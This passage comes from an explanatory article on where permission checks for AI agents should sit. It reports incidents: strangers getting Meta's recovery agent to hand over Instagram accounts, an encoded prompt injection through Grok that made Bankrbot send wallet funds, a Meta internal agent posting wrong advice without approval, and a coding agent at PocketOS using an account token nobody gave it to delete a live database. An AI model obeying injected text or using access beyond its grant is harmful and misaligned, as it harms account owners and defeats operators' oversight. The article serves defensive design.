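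AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* describes a design that also keeps the proof of ownership away from the model. The agent can start a change of address, but the tool sends a secret token to the address already on file. The user gives the token directly to the tool, which then makes the change. Because the agent never sees the token, nobody can persuade it to reveal or misuse the token.

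AI Village points out that outsiders could still misuse this design by making the agent send verification messages to a victim repeatedly. A limit on messages per account would reduce the nuisance. The design also leaves out anyone who has lost access to both the account and its email address. These users need another route, and attackers will then target whatever evidence that route accepts.

Meta says it disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of potentially affected accounts prove their identity again. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) casts some doubt on how quickly this worked. A Meta spokesperson said on a Monday the company had already fixed the problem, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, and members of the Telegram channels claimed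 the method still worked.

According to internal documents seen by Isaac and Tan, Meta paused only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and left its other AI products running. The company has a reason to keep AI support. It told the newspaper that in the previous year automated agents had increased by 30% the number of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts. An address check would preserve most of that benefit, because owners who still control their email address would pass it without extra work.

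### Grok and Bankrbot

In the Instagram case, a stranger spoke directly to the system that held the authority. In a cryptocurrency theft on 4 May 2026, a stranger spoke to one AI system, and a second system treated its reply as an order.

The second system was Bankrbot, which carries out financial transactions that people request in public posts on the social network X. Its operator, Bankr, creates a digital wallet for every X account that interacts with the service, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these wallets belonged to the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which answers questions in public replies.

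CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* pieced together what happened from posts on X and the public record of the transfer. A stranger posted a message in code. Grok decoded it and published the result, which contained a payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot. Bankrbot carried out the instruction by sending 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, from Grok's wallet to the stranger. The stranger had deleted the original message, so CryptoSlate couldn't examine its wording.

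Bankrbot correctly identified the account that posted the instruction, but Grok's account publishes text that strangers ask for, so its name reveals little about who wanted the payment. According to Bankr's founder, who uses the name 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI administered the wallet. The stranger requested the payment using spending authority that belonged to Grok's account. Bankrbot needed to check that someone entitled to spend the wallet's money had ordered the payment, but it accepted a public reply as sufficient.

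#### A gift that widened the wallet's rights

Another change to protected state may have come before the payment. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that unlocked the agent's full transfer functions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) mentions the gift only as something reported. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker identified the token in the wallet beforehand, and the token widened the wallet's privileges but doesn't fully explain the theft.

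If the reports of a gift are correct, an outsider increased another account's rights by sending it a membership. The system did not check that whoever controlled the wallet consented. A service could let anyone send a membership but leave its new powers switched off until the account's owner accepted them. CryptoSlate similarly suggests a separate review whenever a wallet gains new capabilities.

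#### What the theft cost

Nobody seems to dispute the number of tokens, but estimates of their value vary. CryptoSlate puts it at roughly $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto gives about $150,000 for the loss and nearly $174,000 for the tokens' value at the time of the transfer. The AI Incident Database gives about $200,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an automatically generated entry, gives two ranges, $150,000 to $200,000 and $155,000 to $180,000. The differences probably come from the price each source used.

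0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had come back. On the estimates above, the remaining 20% would be worth about $30,000 to $40,000. Some reports described this part as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding security flaws. The DRB Task Force, a group that disputed Bankr's version of events, called the incident theft. It said the attacker had offered to return 80% only after the token's community obtained his personal details.

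#### A block that vanished in a rewrite

An earlier version of Bankr's agent guarded against this kind of attack by ignoring replies from Grok, so that one language model couldn't pass instructions to another. This block existed only in the agent's own code, and the developers dropped it when they rewrote the agent. An automated test that sent the new version a payment instruction from Grok's account would have revealed the missing block before release.

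After the theft, Bankr added a stricter block on Grok's account. Users can also turn off actions triggered by replies on X, restrict the network addresses that may use their keys, and limit what each key permits.

The block protects against only one account that repeats strangers' words. Other chatbots on X might do the same, and Bankr would need to know about each one. Hardy made a similar objection to a compiler that refused the billing file by name, because the directory held other files worth protecting. Turning off actions from replies is a broader solution, but it protects only the wallets whose owners choose it.

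CryptoSlate recommends using code outside the model to check the recipient, the amount and the user's confirmation before any payment. A list of approved recipients would have stopped the transfer to a stranger's wallet, even if the instruction looked convincing. A spending limit would have capped the loss. Neither CryptoSlate nor BeInCrypto mentions any change to how gifted memberships take effect.

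### Wrong advice inside Meta

An agent can also help open up access without using any rights over protected state. This happened inside Meta in March 2026, according to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer to the forum without approval. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta*, adds that the answer was meant only for the employee who requested the analysis.

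The advice was wrong, and an employee acted on it. Futurism reports that for almost two hours, engineers could access large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the company found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

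The spokesperson also defended the agent, saying it had only answered a question. The employee knew the answer came from a bot, and the spokesperson said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks".

This case differs from a confused deputy because no stranger asked for access (the original requester wanted help with a technical question) and the employee who followed the advice apparently had the authority to make the change. A check of that employee's rights would therefore probably have approved it.

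Two other checks were missing. One was an approval step to keep the agent's post private until the engineer approved it. The forum software could have enforced this whatever the agent tried to do. The incident might still have happened, though, because the engineer could have approved the post without noticing that the answer was wrong.

The other missing check was on the effect of the change. The reports don't explain exactly what the employee altered, but software can often work out, before a change takes effect, who would gain access. If a change would open sensitive data to many more people, the system could hold it until a second person approved it. Nobody would need to know whether the idea came from an agent, a colleague or a manual. The reviewer could also judge a list of the people who would gain access and the data they would see, whereas the forum post contained only a plausible-sounding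 explanation.

None of these reports describes a lasting fix. The spokesperson put the responsibility on the employee's judgement, and the label identifying the bot didn't prevent the mistake. At company B, before the administrator granted the role, a preview would show her which bills and payment details a contractor could open with it. She would then have more information than the support agent's claim that contractors usually have that role.

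## Where should the permission check sit, and what should it examine?

When Alice asks the support agent to make her an administrator, the model may respond with the tool call `set_role(user="alice", new_role="admin")`. The service can check this call at several points before it reaches company A's table of roles. These checks differ in what they can examine and in how easily a request can bypass them.

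### One tool call from request to log

Code first validates the arguments. It confirms that the operation exists, that the call has both fields, and that "admin" is a role the service offers. Alice's request passes, because validation tests only whether a request makes sense.

The call then reaches a policy enforcement point, which is code that can block it. The enforcement point sends the call's details to a policy decision point, which compares them with the recorded rights and returns "allow" or "refuse". One program can do both jobs, but separating them lets a service apply the same rules at many enforcement points. If the decision point doesn't respond, the enforcement point has to refuse the call, or an outage would let every call through.

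The decision point finds that Alice may view bills but not change roles, so the enforcement point blocks the call. If she had the right to change roles, the call would go to the back-end service that stores them, which would check her rights again. The service's own check catches requests that arrive by another route and rights that have changed since the first check.

The system logs every call, whatever the outcome. Surapani and colleagues recommend that each entry include the task, the chain of people and programs whose authority the call relied on, the arguments with sensitive values removed, the result, and the rule that matched. An auditor at company A could then see that Alice requested the role through the support agent and which rule stopped her. They also recommend linking entries with hashes, short fingerprints of earlier entries, so that altering an old entry creates a detectable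 mismatch. Such a detailed log contains a good deal of personal data, so the service has to restrict who can read it.

### The fields a model must not fill in

The decision point needs to know who is asking, what role that person has, and which tenant they belong to. In this vulnerable version, the model supplies the role and the tenant:

```
function set_role(args):              # the model wrote all of args
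    if args.caller_role == "admin":
        roles.update(args.tenant, args.user, args.new_role)
```

Alice can tell the agent that she is an administrator, and if the model accepts this, it writes "admin" in the `caller_role` field. The code then checks text that the model wrote, so the check provides no protection. If the model also writes company B in the `tenant` field, the code makes the change in company B.

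The corrected version takes the caller and the tenant from the authenticated session:

```
function set_role(args, session):     # the login system created session
    require_only(args, ["user", "new_role"])
    caller = session.user_id
    tenant = session.tenant_id
    if not roles.has_member(tenant, args.user):
        return refuse()
    if not policy.allows(caller, "set_role", tenant):
        return refuse()
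    roles.update(tenant, args.user, args.new_role)
```

The model still specifies who should receive which role, because that is the content of the request, but it no longer has a field for describing the caller's authority.

*Implement effective data authorization mechanisms to secure your data*, an AWS guide, sets the rule that the model "must not control the context that impacts authorization decisions". In its example, doctors at a medical practice can see patients' medical details but receptionists can't. A receptionist types that he is a doctor and asks for a patient's medical details, and the model calls the tool that fetches them. But the web application has sent his real identity as session attributes, which AWS's agent software passes to the tool without including them in the model's input. The tool's code finds from these attributes that he is a receptionist and withholds the details.

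AWS's sample request contains both a login token and a plain-text field with the receptionist's role. That field is only as reliable as the program that sent it, so it is safer for the back end to verify the token and look up the role itself. A role copied into the session at login may also be hours out of date.

### Combining three sets of rights

Checking Alice's rights stops the agent from lending her its own authority, but the agent and the task should limit the request too. Oso's *Authorization in LLM Applications*, a guide from a company that makes authorisation software, defines the effective permissions of an operation as the overlap between the model's permissions, the user's permissions, and those the task requires. If U is the user's rights, G the agent's rights and T the task's rights, the effective permission is

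E = U ∩ G ∩ T

where ∩ means that a right must appear in every set. Suppose the role-changing tool is still on the support agent's list. When Alice asks to become an administrator, the sets are:

- U = {view A's bills, open tickets for A}
- G = {view A's bills, view B's bills, open tickets for A, open tickets for B, set roles at A, set roles at B}
- T = {set roles at A}

No right appears in all three, so E is empty and the decision point refuses the request. If Alice asks about last month's bill instead, T becomes {view A's bills}, and the request succeeds because the other two sets also contain that right. A service that accepted a right found in either U or G would let Alice set roles at A because the agent can, which is the confused deputy problem again.

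The task's rights, T, matter most when the user has broad rights. Suppose Dana, an administrator at company A, and the agent are both allowed to set roles. If she asks about a bill, T contains only the right to view A's bills, so the agent can't change anyone's role during that task. Ordinary code can set T from the menu item Dana chose when she opened the chat.

A policy language lets developers keep such rules separate from the application's code. In Cedar, one such language, the rule for changing roles could look like this:

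```
permit (
    principal is User,
    action == Action::"setRole",
    resource is Tenant
)
when {
    principal in resource.admins &&
    context.agentRights.contains("setRole") &&
    context.taskRights.contains("setRole")
};

forbid (
    principal is User,
    action == Action::"setRole",
    resource is Tenant
)
unless { principal.tenant == resource };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no `permit` rule matches, and a single matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. The three conditions belong in one `permit` rule because if a developer wrote one rule for users and another for agents, a request would need to match only one of them. The `forbid` rule keeps administrators out of other tenants even if someone later adds a `permit` that is too broad.

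The application must use its own records to fill in the rights that the agent and the task have at that tenant. If the model could write those fields, the rule would have the same weakness as the vulnerable code.

### Prompt, framework, gateway or back end

Developers can place the permission check in the prompt, in the agent framework (the software that runs the model and its tools), in a gateway that tool calls pass through, or in the back-end service that owns the data.

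| Location | What the check can examine | How a request can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation and anything else in the model's input | The model misapplies the rule, or other text in its input overrides the rule |
| Agent framework | The task, the earlier steps and each proposed call | A program calls the back end directly, or a rewrite of the agent drops the check |
| Tool gateway | The operation, its arguments and the identity attached to the call | A program with its own credential for the back end skips the gateway |
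| Back-end service | The current records and the identity attached to the call | The service accepts the agent's shared credential without finding out who the user is |

Surapani and colleagues trace one example through several of these locations. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and then send an email. A check in the framework can refuse both calls because the task only covers reading the calendar. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside recipient. Without information about the task, it must either allow this email or refuse all outside email. Only a check in the email service itself can stop a call that bypasses the framework.

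This example is an argument rather than an experiment, but *Same Action, Different Justification* tested a related problem. It used pairs of runs that ended in the same action, where only one run had proper authorisation. Automated judges received only the tool's name, target and parameters. They scored near zero when the runs differed in what someone had delegated or in whether the chain of delegation could be verified. When the difference was in the chain, they mostly erred by allowing the action.

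A framework's checks can also miss actions that don't use tool calls. Lecture slides from UT Austin give the example of a grading program that sends grades straight to Canvas, a course management system. The framework's permission rules never apply, and the operating system can't distinguish correct grades from incorrect ones.

For protected state, the back-end check should be mandatory because every request to the table of roles passes through the back end, whether it comes from the support agent, the administrators' web page or an overnight script. The framework or gateway can also refuse obvious mistakes early and attach the user's identity and the task to each call. A framework check alone is fragile. Bankr lost its block on Grok's replies when it rewrote its agent.

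### A gateway tested against prompt rules

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that controls both the requests an agent sends and the data it gets back. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the gateway, so they have an interest in the design's success. They tested a simplified version, which they also released.

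The gateway keeps the back end's credential, so the agent never holds it. The platform attaches the agent's identity outside the tool call's arguments, which prevents an agent from escaping its restrictions by naming another agent. A connector then translates the call into an action, a resource and the records and fields involved.

Two policies apply to each call. The data's owner writes one, which sets the maximum anyone can do through the gateway. Each agent also has its own policy, which can only narrow that limit. The gateway permits, refuses or holds the call based on both. It can also narrow a permitted request, for example by limiting a search to one project, and remove records or fields from the response before the model receives it.

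Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules doesn't affect the resulting plan and that an agent's policy can't exceed the owner's. The proof relies on operations such as intersecting two lists of allowed fields or taking the lower of two limits. These give the same result in either order and never add anything. It also requires several conditions:

- The platform identifies the agent correctly, and every request and response passes through the gateway.
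- The gateway refuses calls that no owner rule permits, and the policies and credentials stay fixed while it decides.
- The connector combines the agent's search terms with the policy's restrictions so that both apply, or refuses the call.
- The gateway drops a field from a write only if the back end will then leave the stored value unchanged.
- A held call sends nothing to the back end, and any later approval covers only the exact call that the gateway stored.

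Even when all of these hold, the owner can still set the maximum too high, and the gateway will enforce that mistake faithfully.

The researchers tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. Another model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

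| Outcome | No data rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work completed safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

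The prompt rules greatly reduced direct disclosure in the agents' final answers, but the models still received almost as much protected data, and most of the forbidden changes still happened. In a separate comparison using Sonnet, the failure rate was 58.6% even with a model reviewing the agent's messages, because the review happened only after the tools had run.

Some tasks were very similar, so the researchers also calculated an estimate that weighted each group of similar tasks equally. By that measure, adding the gateway to the prompt rules reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 27.7 to 54.9). A fault in the simulated search function affected 116 runs, but excluding them changed the estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points.

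The fall in fulfilled tasks partly reflects the test's design. The policy required the gateway to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks, and none of those counted as fulfilled. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks where the gateway narrowed the request or response. Only five tasks needed no intervention, which is too few to show how often the gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

The evidence is also stronger for reading data than for changing it. The released version has only limited controls on writes, and the prompted agents completed few forbidden changes even without the gateway. The most relevant result for a table of roles is the fall from 5.5% to zero, but it comes from a narrow set of simulated writes.

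The gateway also couldn't stop agents from working out hidden facts. In four of 1,065 runs, an agent reconstructed a protected email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. The gateway also removed an email field from search results, but searches still used the field. Another agent searched it for parts of addresses and learned from the number of matches which parts it contained.

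### Rights that change before the action runs

Suppose Dana asks the agent at 9:00 to give a contractor access to company A's bills. Code confirms that she is an administrator, and the agent starts on other parts of her request. At 9:05, company A removes her administrator role. At 9:10, the agent gives the contractor access, relying on the check from 9:00.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes it as a general weakness of delegating authority to agents. It adds that current frameworks don't record whether the person who made a delegation can still redirect or revoke it when the action runs.

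*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five, an approval stayed in force after a change that should have ended it. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product still ran it after someone had rewritten it. In the other twelve, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. A check therefore has to confirm both that the approval is still valid and that it covers the exact action.

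#### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the system require at least one complete justification at the moment a change becomes permanent. A justification is complete if the approval is still in force, the facts it depended on are still true, any required earlier steps have finished, the request exactly matches what someone approved, and nobody has cancelled the work the request belongs to.

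Checking these conditions separately can combine pieces of two invalid approvals. Suppose someone gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket then changes to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is in force but covers an old version, while approval 4 covers the current version but is no longer in force. A program that looks for any approval in force, and then for any approval of the current version, finds both and allows the change. In symbols, it tests whether

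for every condition c, there is a justification J that meets c

when it should test whether

there is a justification J that meets every condition c.

This particular mistake appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories.

#### What agents do after a revocation

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice such changes on their own. The prompt told each model to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each run, the system withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The table shows how often the model completed the task without authority.

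| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's API refused some requests. The strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice, but most of them often did not use a status tool that would have shown the change. Even a perfectly obedient model would have gone ahead when nothing in its input showed that an approval had ended.

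The facts behind an approval can also change when the model has no chance to react. LangChain, a widely used agent framework, accepts an approval and later runs the approved call without checking again. Santos-Grueiro changed the relevant facts between approval and execution, and LangChain carried out all 28 writes without valid authority. Adding a check at the tool and the back end blocked all 28 in matching runs.

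#### Making the check part of the write

Checking again just before the write narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In one test, separate services held the approval and the ticket. Code that read both again before writing caught approvals revoked before that reading but missed every approval revoked after it. The back end needs to check and write in one indivisible step, which databases call a transaction:

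```
begin transaction
    lock the caller's role record
    if policy.allows(caller, "set_role", tenant):
        roles.update(tenant, args.user, args.new_role)
commit
```

While the lock is in place, nobody can remove Dana's role, so Company A's removal takes effect either before the check, which then fails, or after the write, which was valid when it happened.

When another service holds the approval, one database can't lock both records. Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation, a permission that covers one exact change, expires soon and works only once. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. If Dana loses her role before a reservation is used, the reservation still works until it expires, so a longer expiry time leaves more time for harm from a revoked approval.

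The checks add little time. Santos-Grueiro's checker added less than a millisecond on average, compared with a simpler one, to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. Simultaneous changes to the same record were a bigger problem. When sixteen requests tried to change one record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen failed because their reservations covered a version that no longer existed.

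Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, and the agents' tasks were synthetic, so the study can't show how often approvals go stale in practice. The finding about checks before a write depends less on the sample because it follows from the order of events.

#### Updating part of an approval

If every change cancelled every earlier approval, users would have to confirm the same things repeatedly. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording which facts each part of an approval depends on. For example, if a user has a booking for two passengers and changes passenger B's travel date, the system cancels its record of B's flight and price but keeps everything about passenger A. If B's new fare is $120 and the user's limit for B is $100, the system asks only whether to raise that limit. If a request breaks a business rule the user has no right to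 waive, the system refuses without asking.

Each fact and approval has a version number. Before sending a call, the system compares the versions it relied on with the current ones and withholds the call if any has changed. As described, this comparison happens before the call leaves the agent's framework, so a fact or approval could still change before the back end writes. A service protecting roles would also need the back end's transaction to guard against such changes.

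Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on 164 simulated airline and retail tasks. The number of runs with at least one unsafe change fell from 75 to 8 out of 492. Overall task success matched or exceeded the unprotected agent's in five of the six combinations of model and domain.

In a separate test of changing permissions, the system could ask for up to four missing facts or approvals per case. It completed 91.7% of cases safely, compared with 25% when it discarded all earlier approvals and started again. When it reused old approvals without checking them, it appeared to succeed in 87.5% of cases but completed only 25% safely. These results depend on developers having listed every dependency correctly, and the test used simulated users, who may be more patient than real ones.

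### Tasks that nobody foresaw

People give agents open-ended instructions, and nobody can write a rule for each one. Dana might ask the support agent to "sort out our billing", which could mean correcting an address, disputing a charge or removing a former employee's access.

The rules apply to operations, so the people who write them don't have to foresee these tasks. However the agent interprets Dana's request, it can change protected state only through operations that developers have built, such as setting a role or correcting a balance. An unexpected plan still consists of these operations, and the decision point can check each one. If a new operation has no rule, the service refuses it.

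The objection is stronger against the task's rights, because someone or something has to work out what "sort out our billing" permits. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose in *PAuth* to authorise only the specific operations that a written task implies. An instruction to send Bob $100 would allow only that transfer, whereas current systems often grant a general right to make transfers. Surapani and colleagues warn that a task's limits can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could make them too broad.

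The intersection limits the damage from such a mistake. If a model interprets Dana's request far too broadly, T may contain every operation the service offers, but E still can't exceed what both Dana and the agent may do. The service loses the extra protection of a narrow task, but Alice still can't become an administrator.

Rules that check one operation at a time also miss harm that builds up over several permitted operations, as with the searches that revealed hidden email addresses. Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that limits an agent's total use of information to what its task needs. A service can more easily limit repeated changes when it keeps a running total, such as the number of refunds it has paid to one customer.

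Fixed rules can also block harmless work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval applied to a whole version of a ticket, so the system rejected the write even though the only change was to a field the task didn't use. The policy could have named only the fields that mattered, but someone would have had to identify them.

A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the result after losing permission to publish to the live version. In 11 of 12 runs with the three strongest models, the agent instead published to a separate test version, which the instructions named as the fallback and which it had separate permission to use. The support agent could similarly prepare a role change that it can't make itself and direct Dana to the administrators' page to finish it.

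## How narrow can an agent's own authority be made?

The permission check limits each request to what the user, the agent and the task all allow. The agent's own rights tend to grow, because staff add a right when a task fails and have little reason to remove it afterwards. If the user also has broad rights and the task is vague, the check does very little to limit a mistake.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights needed for the job. The main purpose of this rule, which they called least privilege, is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a right.

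Developers can apply the principle to the support agent that companies A and B share by removing tools the agent doesn't need, limiting what each remaining tool can change, limiting what each tool's credential permits, and shortening how long that credential works.

### Splitting up a general tool

Removing a tool is the simplest step. If the support agent no longer has the old role-changing tool, a request from Alice can't cause the agent to call it. For the tools that remain, Android Developers recommends simple, single-purpose tools, such as one that reads one type of user setting, over an open-ended tool that can run any command.

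Suppose the support agent has this general tool:

```
update_account(account_id, changes)
```

The `changes` argument can contain any field, because the developer wanted one tool to cover address corrections, language settings and anything else that came up. The account record also holds each user's role and the company's credit balance, so the model can request a change to either by naming the field. A developer could replace the tool with four narrower ones.

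| Tool | What the model fills in | What the code can do |
|---|---|---|
| `set_invoice_address` | Street, city, postcode and country | Change those four fields |
| `set_language` | A language from a fixed list | Change the display language |
| `request_email_change` | The new address | Send a confirmation message to the address already on file |
| `request_role_change` | The user and the role | Open a ticket for the company's administrators |

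None of these tools can change a role or a balance, and their code identifies the caller and the company from the login session. The email tool only starts the process of changing an address, because the service sends password resets there, and outsiders took over Instagram accounts through such resets. A developer who built a general tool instead might never have considered the email field separately.

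Narrow tools offer less protection if the code behind them can still write anything. OWASP gives the example of a tool for reading data that connects to the database with an account that can also update, insert and delete. A mistake in the tool's code could then expose all of those rights. In PostgreSQL, a developer can give the address tool its own database account with only these rights:

```
GRANT SELECT (tenant_id) ON accounts TO address_tool;
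GRANT UPDATE (street, city, postcode, country)
    ON accounts TO address_tool;
```

The database now prevents this account from changing a role or a balance, even if the tool's code is wrong. It would still let the tool change another company's address, so the code also has to check the tenant.

### Service accounts and delegated tokens

A tool usually identifies itself to other systems in one of two ways. With a service account, it logs in as a program, as the support agent does with its shared credential, and the account needs every right any of its users might need. With a delegated user token, the tool presents a credential that identifies Alice and carries some of her rights. Android Developers recommends that a model acting for a user use that user's permissions, so that the model can't do anything the user couldn't.

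Service accounts still make sense for work that no user requested, such as a nightly report. Each job should have its own account, so that the report's credential can't also be used to issue refunds.

Most delegated tokens follow OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. Alice logs in to an authorisation server, which gives the program an access token. The token lists scopes, which are named rights such as `billing:read`. A scope limits what the program may do with Alice's rights and shouldn't add to them, so the back end still has to check what Alice herself is allowed to do.

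Scopes are often too coarse. `billing:write` might cover both correcting an address and cancelling a contract. RFC 9396, a 2023 internet standard for rich authorization requests, lets a program ask for something more specific in a structured form:

```
"authorization_details": [{
    "type": "account_settings",
    "actions": ["update_invoice_address"],
    "identifier": "company-a"
}]
```

The authorisation server can show these details to the user for approval and attach them to the token. The standard defines the format, but each service has to decide what its types and actions mean and then enforce them.

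An agent often has a broader token than one call needs. RFC 8693, the 2020 standard for token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another. The support agent sends the server Alice's token and its own, names the service it wants to reach, and asks for a particular scope. In simplified form, the new token might contain:

```
sub:    alice                    # whose rights apply
act:    support-agent            # which program is acting
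aud:    billing-service          # which service may accept it
scope:  invoice_address:write
exp:    five minutes after issue
```

The billing service can check Alice's rights and still record that the agent made the call. RFC 8693 also permits impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Alice, so the agent's actions look the same as hers in the log. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the authorisation server needs its own rule to narrow it.

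#### Why a tool server may not pass a token on

The `aud` field, short for audience, matters when a request passes through several services. Under the Model Context Protocol, a client connects to a tool server, which may then call a billing service. The protocol's authorisation rules require the tool server to accept only tokens issued for it and forbid it from passing the client's token to another service.

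If the billing service accepted a token meant for the tool server, anyone who obtained that token could call the billing service directly, bypassing the tool server's checks and limits. Any other server that received such a token could do the same, so one compromised tool server could endanger every service that accepts its clients' tokens. The billing service's log might also show the client as the caller and omit the tool server in between.

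The tool server has to get a separate token for the billing service, either through token exchange or by asking the user to authorise it there. This keeps a token from working at a service it wasn't issued for, but doesn't determine whether a particular call is appropriate. Suresh and Gao point out that the protocol doesn't standardise checks on a call's purpose, the source of its arguments, or the steps that must come before it.

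### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

With token exchange, an agent must ask the authorisation server each time it needs a narrower token. Some capability tokens let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a function that turns a key and some text into a short code from which nobody can practically work out the key.

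The service starts with a secret key K and a token identifier, and computes a first signature. Each new restriction c then produces a new signature, using the previous one as the key:

s₀ = H(K, identifier)

sᵢ = H(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

Suppose the support agent holds a billing token with signature s₀. Before the agent hands a job to a helper agent, its software adds the restriction "invoice addresses only", computes s₁, and passes on the restricted token with s₁ but not s₀. The helper can add "expires at 9:05" by computing s₂. It can't remove the first restriction, because that requires s₀, which it can't calculate from s₁. The service knows K, so it can recompute each signature and reject a token whose restrictions someone has altered.

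The support agent still holds the broader token. If the helper can read it from a shared file, restricting the helper's own copy achieves nothing.

### A forgotten token at PocketOS

In spring 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* reports founder Jer Crane's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and one call to Railway, which hosted the database, removed the live data in nine seconds.

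The agent found a token stored on the user's machine that nobody had given it for this purpose, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It was an account token, which reaches everything in a customer's account. Railway also offered workspace tokens, project tokens that customers can limit to a single environment, and OAuth tokens for outside apps. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

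The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour may not reveal the real cause, but with a project token limited to the test environment, a wrong guess would probably have led only to an error message.

Removing tools from the agent's list would have helped only if the developers had also removed its ability to run commands, because the agent needed only one command and the token to carry out the deletion. A shorter token lifetime would have helped if the token had expired before the agent found it. But the deletion took nine seconds, so even a token that lasted thirty seconds would have allowed it. Short lifetimes protect mainly against the use of forgotten or stolen tokens, and much less against misuse during a task.

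Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API erased them immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the API now has the same 48-hour delay. The company also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had reported the backups lost after the agent's call, but Railway later recovered the data.

These changes make a mistaken deletion reversible but don't narrow any token. An agent that finds an account token can still interrupt every project in the account, or read secret data, which can't be undone. Abdelwahab promises to look again at how customers create tokens, and recommends Railway's newer tool server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects and stores none on disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong thing, so his claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to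 "go rogue" is too strong.

### Least agency

OWASP calls this kind of weakness excessive agency, which can come from too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy. PocketOS had at least too many permissions and too much autonomy, since the token gave access to the live database and the agent could delete the database without anyone confirming.

Excessive agency rose from eighth place in OWASP's first list of risks for language-model applications to third in 2026, according to the security company ThreatLocker. For the latest edition, OWASP (2026) compared experts' rankings with thousands of recorded incidents. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, says in OWASP's announcement that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity backs the project and has a commercial interest in the subject, but the comparison with incidents means the ranking doesn't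 rest on opinion alone.

OWASP's separate list for agents divides the problem more finely, distinguishing the misuse of legitimate tools from the abuse of identities and privileges, as when leaked credentials let an agent act far beyond its intended scope (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*). Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* explains the list's principle of least agency as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks.

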